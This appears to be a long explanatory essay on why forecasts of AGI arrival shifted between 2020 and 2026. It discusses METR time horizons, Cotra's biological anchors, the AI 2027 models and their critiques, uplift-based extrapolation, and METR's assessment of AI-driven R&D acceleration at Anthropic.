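In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, and pointed to agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answering questions. His new range of 4 to 19 years was slightly later in calendar years than his previous one (2029–2044 instead of 2028–2043), though PPC Land, a trade publication, described it as a significant acceleration. He also said there was "a good chance" of superintelligent AI within 10 years, which is better evidence that he had shortened his timeline again.

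### The reasoning models

During 2024, many people thought progress in chatbots was slowing. That September, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, and in December it announced o3. These models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI trained them by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%.

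This contradicted the idea that language models had plateaued and that advanced mathematics was still far beyond them. Heads of AI companies soon made confident statements. As Wiblin recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "a country of geniuses" in a data centre within two to three years.

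Only Hassabis clearly revised his forecast, since he had spoken of ten years the previous autumn. Altman gave no date. Amodei said in 2023 that an AI able to pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. In 2025 he predicted a similar wait for a more demanding milestone, which could mean he still expected progress to follow roughly the same path.

The case for short timelines also relied on the hope that reasoning learned on checkable problems would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event. FrontierMath provided no evidence about that, and the hope faded during 2025. Wiblin adds that more than two thirds of the improvement seems to have come from giving the models more time to think, which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate. AI kept improving at mathematics, and now that it solves important open problems, solving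 a quarter of FrontierMath no longer looks remarkable.

### METR's time-horizon study

By early 2025 AI systems could beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) proposed task length as an explanation. The best models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a skilled person under 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours. Exams consist of short tasks, so a model could score well on them and still fail at most jobs.

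*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. The researchers collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a program. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no recorded time.

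Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability of success:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

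The last step was to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line to the points. In the original study, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A later version of the study, which added o3, found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

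Going from o3's 110 minutes to a 167-hour working month takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years, which points to the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues put their central estimate at mid-2029 because o3 was above the long-run trend. A trend fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 gave a much earlier date, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on seven models.

Large measurement errors would have a limited effect on the extrapolation. If every horizon were really ten times shorter, the projected date would be 3.3 doublings, or about two years, later. This matters because the horizon depends heavily on whose time is used. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. The projection would change more if the doubling rate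 changed, or if the trend were different in ordinary work, which is rarely scored automatically and where colleagues and circumstances keep changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's collection, although they improved on them at a similar pace. The choice of curve also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's later collection of 228 tasks and found an alternative curve that predicted success better.

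Wiblin calls METR's graph "very influential", and the AI Futures Project uses time horizons to forecast when its Automated Coder will arrive. But the study came too late to explain most of the shortening since 2020. The Metaculus median for AGI had already fallen to 2031 by January 2025, and the company heads had already made their statements. The study's larger effect was to give forecasters a trend to extend and argue about.

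### Results, computing power and social influence

Capability results are the most likely main cause. Aaronson, Bengio and Hinton all say they changed their minds after seeing what models could do, and each names an earlier belief that the models contradicted. People's accounts of their own reasons are imperfect evidence, but the timing is consistent with this explanation. Bengio revised his timeline after months of using ChatGPT, and Hassabis revised his after the first reasoning models appeared.

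The growth in computing power was mostly already known before 2020. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the computation behind the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. On its own, this showed only that companies were spending more. The scaling laws and GPT-3 gave people a reason to expect that the spending would produce new abilities, so the two kinds of evidence cannot be cleanly separated. Further growth surprised some forecasters, including the superforecasters of 2022. None of the three scientists gives investment as a reason for moving his date.

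Social influence is harder to measure. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", which is evidence against simple imitation. But they had seen the same public chatbots, and in his essay Bengio credits a talk by Hinton for the argument that human-level AI would soon become superhuman. In early 2025 the *AI 2027* scenario reached a huge audience, and Wiblin thinks the coverage "definitely shifted the vibes". Lifland's account of his earlier revision suggests that social influence shifted specialists' timelines by up to a few years.

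In the researchers' surveys, the dates for narrower tasks moved by only a year on average, far less than the date for HLMI. If respondents had reassessed each ability in light of the new results, the narrower dates would probably have moved more. The pattern looks more like a change in general outlook, which daily use of a chatbot and worried statements by famous colleagues could produce. The contrast is less stark than it seems, though, because a year is a larger share of a short wait than of a long one.

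Social pressure may also have kept timelines long before 2023. Aaronson describes how people who predict a specific radical change are ridiculed, even when its prerequisites seem to be in place. He thinks he was wrong to demand proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and to treat "I don't know" as if it meant that things would stay much the same. If many researchers did the same, a product that everyone could try would have shortened their timelines more than the papers of 2020 and 2022 did, even where it gave them little new evidence.

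## How do forecasters turn evidence into a date?

Forecasters who have just seen an impressive new model still have to decide how many years to take off their forecasts. Many do it by feel. Those who calculate a date usually choose a quantity they can measure, such as training computation, estimate how much of it the milestone requires, and project its growth. If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, the calculation is short:

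wait = doubling time × log₂(level required ÷ level now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed, so a required level eight times the present level is three doublings away. New results from AI companies are mostly evidence about the present level and the doubling time. The required level is harder to estimate because nobody has reached the milestone.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report estimates when some project could afford enough computation, counted in single arithmetic operations, to train such a model.

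Nobody knew how much computation general intelligence would require. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount is enough, and she estimated that amount in six ways, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to her report, gives her median and weight for each.

| Anchor | Computation needed to train the model | Median (operations) | Weight |
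|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
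| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | what all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures are far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because engineers seldom match nature's efficiency, and because it implied that AI systems of the time were already fairly likely to be transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that they computed, on average, as fast as a nematode worm.

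The estimates based on brain-sized networks took more steps. Cotra started from the number of operations a brain performs while taking in one second's worth of data. She set the network's number of parameters using the ratio of parameters to operations in existing networks, then used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. The computation needed for each example depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, and is unrelated to METR's time horizon. The effective horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be days or years for learning a difficult new skill. Cotra considered the effective horizon length the largest uncertainty in her forecast.

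The other half of the method estimates how much computation a project can afford. Cotra assumed that, from 2025 on, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. Adjusted for better algorithms, the computation a project could afford would therefore double about 1.3 times a year, or grow tenfold every two and a half years. A tenfold error in an anchor would thus shift the date it implies by only about two and a half years, as long as no trend had reached its limit.

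The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so mainly because she had lowered the bar for what the AI must be able to do. She had been imagining a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting AI would soon help build the more capable one. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field progress ten times faster would cut the wait to one year.

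The lower bar also weakened Cotra's case for long effective horizons. She had thought that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which might require very long training episodes. She now doubted that the first such models would need to do this, and gave explicit weight to a model much like GPT-3 but scaled up to about the size of a brain.

Actual progress in AI came further down Cotra's list of reasons. Deep learning had not stalled, but she had already given it an 80% chance of scaling far enough. Results on some benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters predicted, though she wasn't sure how much weight to give that. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. On her original trends, that correction alone moves the date about two and a half years earlier. Unlike Bengio and Hinton,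 Cotra changed her date mainly because she had rethought what AI would need to do.

One piece of evidence pushed Cotra toward a later date. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that developers could get better models from the same computation by using more data and fewer parameters. Cotra's method sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data, so her estimate of the computation needed to train it rose. A commenter on her post objected that finding a more efficient way to train models should never lengthen a timeline. The objection seems right, which suggests that the anchors are more useful as a rough guide to scale than as a way of interpreting each new result.

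### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the whole method was unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date depends on hardware, on knowledge of how to build AI, and on how much hardware AI requires at each level of knowledge, but that forecasters can graph only the hardware. He thinks brains and computers use computation so differently that how much one needs is no guide to how much the other needs. He compares the method to predicting that AI will arrive once computers have 20 watts available, because a brain runs on 20 watts.

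Yudkowsky cites a precedent from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain with future supercomputers and predicted strong AI for about 2010. Supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had specified two years early, in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's did.

Yudkowsky argued that estimates of the computation AI needs will predictably be too high if they rely on today's methods, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and their knowledge accumulates. He therefore did not conclude that AI was further off. He tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If algorithms improve as slowly as she supposed, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the computation, which he found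 absurd.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report sets a loose upper limit on when AI will arrive. He argued that by the time a project can afford the brute-force route, someone will have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so it matters little whether AI ends up resembling the deep learning of 2020. Against Platt's law, he noted that his own median was 40 years away and that he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15. He also thought Moravec had done rather well, because if AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 is better than the common assumption that AI was nowhere near.

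Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT, with decades of refinement, would probably be enough. Progress since then has favoured Karnofsky on this point. But if 2050 was a loose upper limit, as his defence implies, the median should have been earlier. Karnofsky explains that he and Cotra both adjusted towards later dates because they felt that such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

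Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate was 3 times. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a simple benchmark. Even without that adjustment, the study implied only about 1.7 times a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious savings. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

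Effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, while the original forecast assumed 3.6 times, according to Astral Codex Ten. By a rough calculation, that difference moves the date from 2041 to 2031. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and the most heavily weighted anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, 11.5 factors of ten higher. Starting from 2020, closing that gap takes 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Raising the anchor tenfold would add only a year or two in either case, so the growth rate mattered far more than the questions about worms and evolution on which critics spent much of their effort.

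In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. That date is close to many current forecasts, but the match doesn't confirm the method, since transformative AI has not arrived. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and his test of the past had identified the input that proved wrong. He expected a new paradigm, which has not appeared. Instead, existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

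### Time horizons

Computation is only indirectly connected to what an AI can do. METR's time-horizon study offered a measure closer to real work, and within weeks the AI Futures Project was extrapolating it for *AI 2027* to forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes a second model, which forecast when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks and then added time for the gap between the benchmark and real work.

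*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reconstructs the time-horizon model from its code. The model starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real jobs, while a colleague chose a month and a half. The model adds a few months for the AI to become cheap, then shortens the wait to allow for AI's help with research along the way. The team ran the model many times, varying most inputs, to get a range of dates.

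The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. They gave a little under half the probability to steady doubling and about the same to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how this choice affects the first step of the calculation, assuming 167 working hours in a month and leaving out the later adjustments.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait with steady doubling | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
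|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The disagreement over the required horizon changes the forecast date by more than two years if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and by eight months if the doublings accelerate. The difference is smaller on the accelerating curve because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on). Added together, the doubling times never exceed 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon by then, whatever the starting horizon.

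titotal made this the centre of his critique. On the accelerating curve, an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would reach the ten-year requirement only eight months later. When a Reddit user made that change in the full simulation, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. A forecast that barely depends on how capable AI is today is not really an extrapolation from today's AI. Yet the team had fixed the 10% figure without giving a range for it, although few inputs mattered more.

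He also found the arguments for acceleration weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer for release, they were further apart in time from newer models than their release dates imply, so the true trend is slower. Lifland agreed to remove that argument. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast because he thought any precise date would make people overconfident. He advised people to choose plans that would still work if they turned out to be badly wrong about AI.

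The AI Futures Project paid the critic titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The main one was a bug in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up research, and fixing it delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the team itself, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team called this a substantial change but a normal one for a young field, and argued that the alternative to a flawed model was intuition alone.

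The team stood by the accelerating curve and said it should have given it more weight. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The team also expects later doublings to be easier. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new skills, while an AI that can manage a thousand-year project probably needs little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

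The argument about infinity shows that growth must speed up at some point before AI surpasses people at everything, but not that the speed-up had begun by 2025 or how strong it is. If each doubling takes 2% less time than the one before, rather than 10% less, AI would reach the ten-year requirement in 63 months instead of 37. The argument doesn't favour either percentage, and a few years of noisy measurements can't settle which is right.

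The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025, still uses the time horizon, but indirectly. It estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to reach the required horizon, then simulates when a leading company will have that much, given the growth in its chips and staff and the help it gets from AI.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that shortens the forecast by a little over six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he had also just lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which probably mattered more. If the present horizon is one hour and the required horizon is a working year of 2,000 hours, the requirement is 11 doublings away. Those would take 60 months at the old pace and 44 at the new one,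 a difference of 16 months. The full model is more complicated than this arithmetic, but the comparison shows why a few new data points on METR's graph can move a forecast by more than a year.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes a similar but simpler calculation. If the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 170 days, it will reach one month in about four years. The author expects automation to begin speeding up AI research at that point, but he has little confidence that the trend will last that long. Growth in computing power will probably slow towards the end of the period, while task length might by then be growing faster than exponentially, so the estimate could be too early or too late.

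### Uplift

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to see the required horizon as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies.

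Their simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the gain that AI provides. The formula is otherwise the same as before:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the forecast date for the Automated Coder is May 2028.

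The evidence for the present uplift is badly scattered. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself considers too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Changing only this input, and keeping Kokotajlo's other two, gives these results:

| Uplift now | Source | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
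|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR, low end | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR, high end | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 |

Each halving of the present gain adds five months to the forecast, so when the gain is small, small differences in it change the date a lot. The two ends of METR's range, 4% and 20%, give forecasts nearly a year apart.

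The required uplift matters less. Using the full AI Futures Model's figure of 32 instead of 20 would add only three and a half months. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where members of the same team chose requirements ranging from six weeks to ten years.

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it. Its estimate relies heavily on self-reports from Anthropic's employees. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months, because Mythos Preview, Anthropic's new model at the time, was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would shorten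 his wait from 21 months to 15.

Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. The estimated doubling time is still correct if they exaggerate by the same proportion in every survey, but if their exaggeration has grown as the models improved, the true doubling time is longer and the forecast date should be later. Surveys of the same people can't distinguish these cases, so experiments like METR's deserve more weight than their awkward results might suggest.

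The team tried a third measure, the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues find "somewhat encouraging". This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because each forecaster chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they accept that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

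The full version of the uplift model adds acceleration back in. As AI takes over more of the coding, it speeds up the research that improves AI, which shortens the doubling time. The authors expect this to matter less than it does for time horizons, because the gain should grow almost exponentially until AI is close to the milestone. Kokotajlo's published median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple formula gives.

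Finally, forecasters adjust the model's output for what they think it leaves out. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60% because the model seemed too confident. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He did the same in 2025, when he put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's date. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

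## Why did timelines lengthen in 2025 and shorten again in 2026?

Kokotajlo and Lifland documented both swings in the most detail, publishing new median forecasts every few months and usually giving their reasons. The table combines figures from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and colleagues, and Lifland and colleagues. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company reaches the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

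| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
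| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | – |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance by the end of 2027, across all the authors | the same |

The AGI dates forecast in April 2026 are approximate, because the authors reported only that their forecasts had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The forecasts from August onwards assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. By November 2026, at least one author expected AGI sooner than Kokotajlo had in April 2025.

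### Disappointment in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and much of the public considered it a flop. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been an obvious leap over the previous model, and many people expected another. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the model "a small step for intelligence" but a giant leap for ordinary users. But 80,000 Hours points out that on the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 was in line with the faster trend that had begun in 2024. The public's disappointment is better evidence of what people had hoped for than of how fast AI was improving.

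Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also lengthened his timeline that month. He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a 50% time horizon of about eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short, or about ten months behind at the pace he now expected. In a Redwood Research post, he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

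Greenblatt made this change in a year of unusually fast progress. He estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. But horizons would have to double every 96 days for AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected more than a year to pass before AI could replace research engineers, and up to another year and a half before it could do the rest of AI research.

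In July 2025, METR published a trial called *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

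The trial covered only experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, and METR's later experiment found a small speed-up. But the trial directly changed at least one forecast. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that month, partly because of this result and partly because of the corrections to the *AI 2027* model. The trial also showed that programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, which matters for interpreting the 2026 staff surveys.

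Reasoning models were also expensive. According to 80,000 Hours, some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer, so companies could not just give them ten times longer to think. Training them was inefficient too, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this training might be one-millionth as efficient, per unit of computation, as learning to predict text. Many forecasters concluded that the gains of 2024 and 2025 were largely a one-off. Part of that argument has since weakened. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites new evidence from that year that longer thinking had mattered less than people believed.

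Another doubt was whether language models could learn on the job. A new employee improves a great deal in the first few months, whereas a language model soon stops improving. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in June 2025 that this was a bigger obstacle to adoption than stodgy management. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called AI agents "slop" in October and thought it would take another decade to make them work.

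Critics also questioned how much better coding would speed up AI research. Writing software is only part of an AI company's work, so even free and instant code would leave other bottlenecks. Improvements also get harder to find, so a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. The original *AI 2027* model left this effect out. When the AI Futures Project included it in its December 2025 model, that added one to two years to the forecast, according to 80,000 Hours. Lifland had already moved his AGI median to 2035 in November because of the new model's early results. Kokotajlo's simpler explanation that month was that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

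### Coding agents, revenue and mathematics

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. In December, tens of thousands of programmers using it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that they could hand over substantial projects. Two months after his "slop" remark, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Yet there had been no visible progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Wiblin attributes the change to more data and computation, which had made mistakes so rare that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

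A small change in reliability can have this effect. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 99.7% of the time finishes 74%. Programmers would see a sudden change, although the two agents differ by less than one percentage point per step.

Measurements soon supported the programmers' impression. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks to its collection and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised results, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half, and in April both moved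 their medians for the Automated Coder earlier by more than a year. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI would soon automate their work.

By July the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had hardly any tasks long enough to test them. Wiblin warns that a 50% success rate is less useful than it sounds. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at that level always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. A company can let the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but people still have to do the ones it never completes.

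Revenue was a second sign that the agents were useful. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration could come from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company's did.

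Anthropic's growth did speed up for a few months. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and Wiblin calculates that it had been growing 85-fold a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that growth then slowed to 47% over the previous quarter, which is less than fivefold a year. Demand for chips is harder to dismiss as enthusiasm. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, but the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July.

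In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. As Wiblin describes it, the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few had looked for a counterexample, and the proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. All the ideas in the proof were already in the literature, but nobody had combined them. The result weakened the view that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. However, correct answers in mathematics, as in programming, are comparatively easy to check, so progress there is weaker evidence about work with no clear right answer.

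### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this measured whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR studied that question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

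METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

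The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It also applies only to well-specified tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a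 colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The agreement offers some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, but both estimates come from Anthropic's records.

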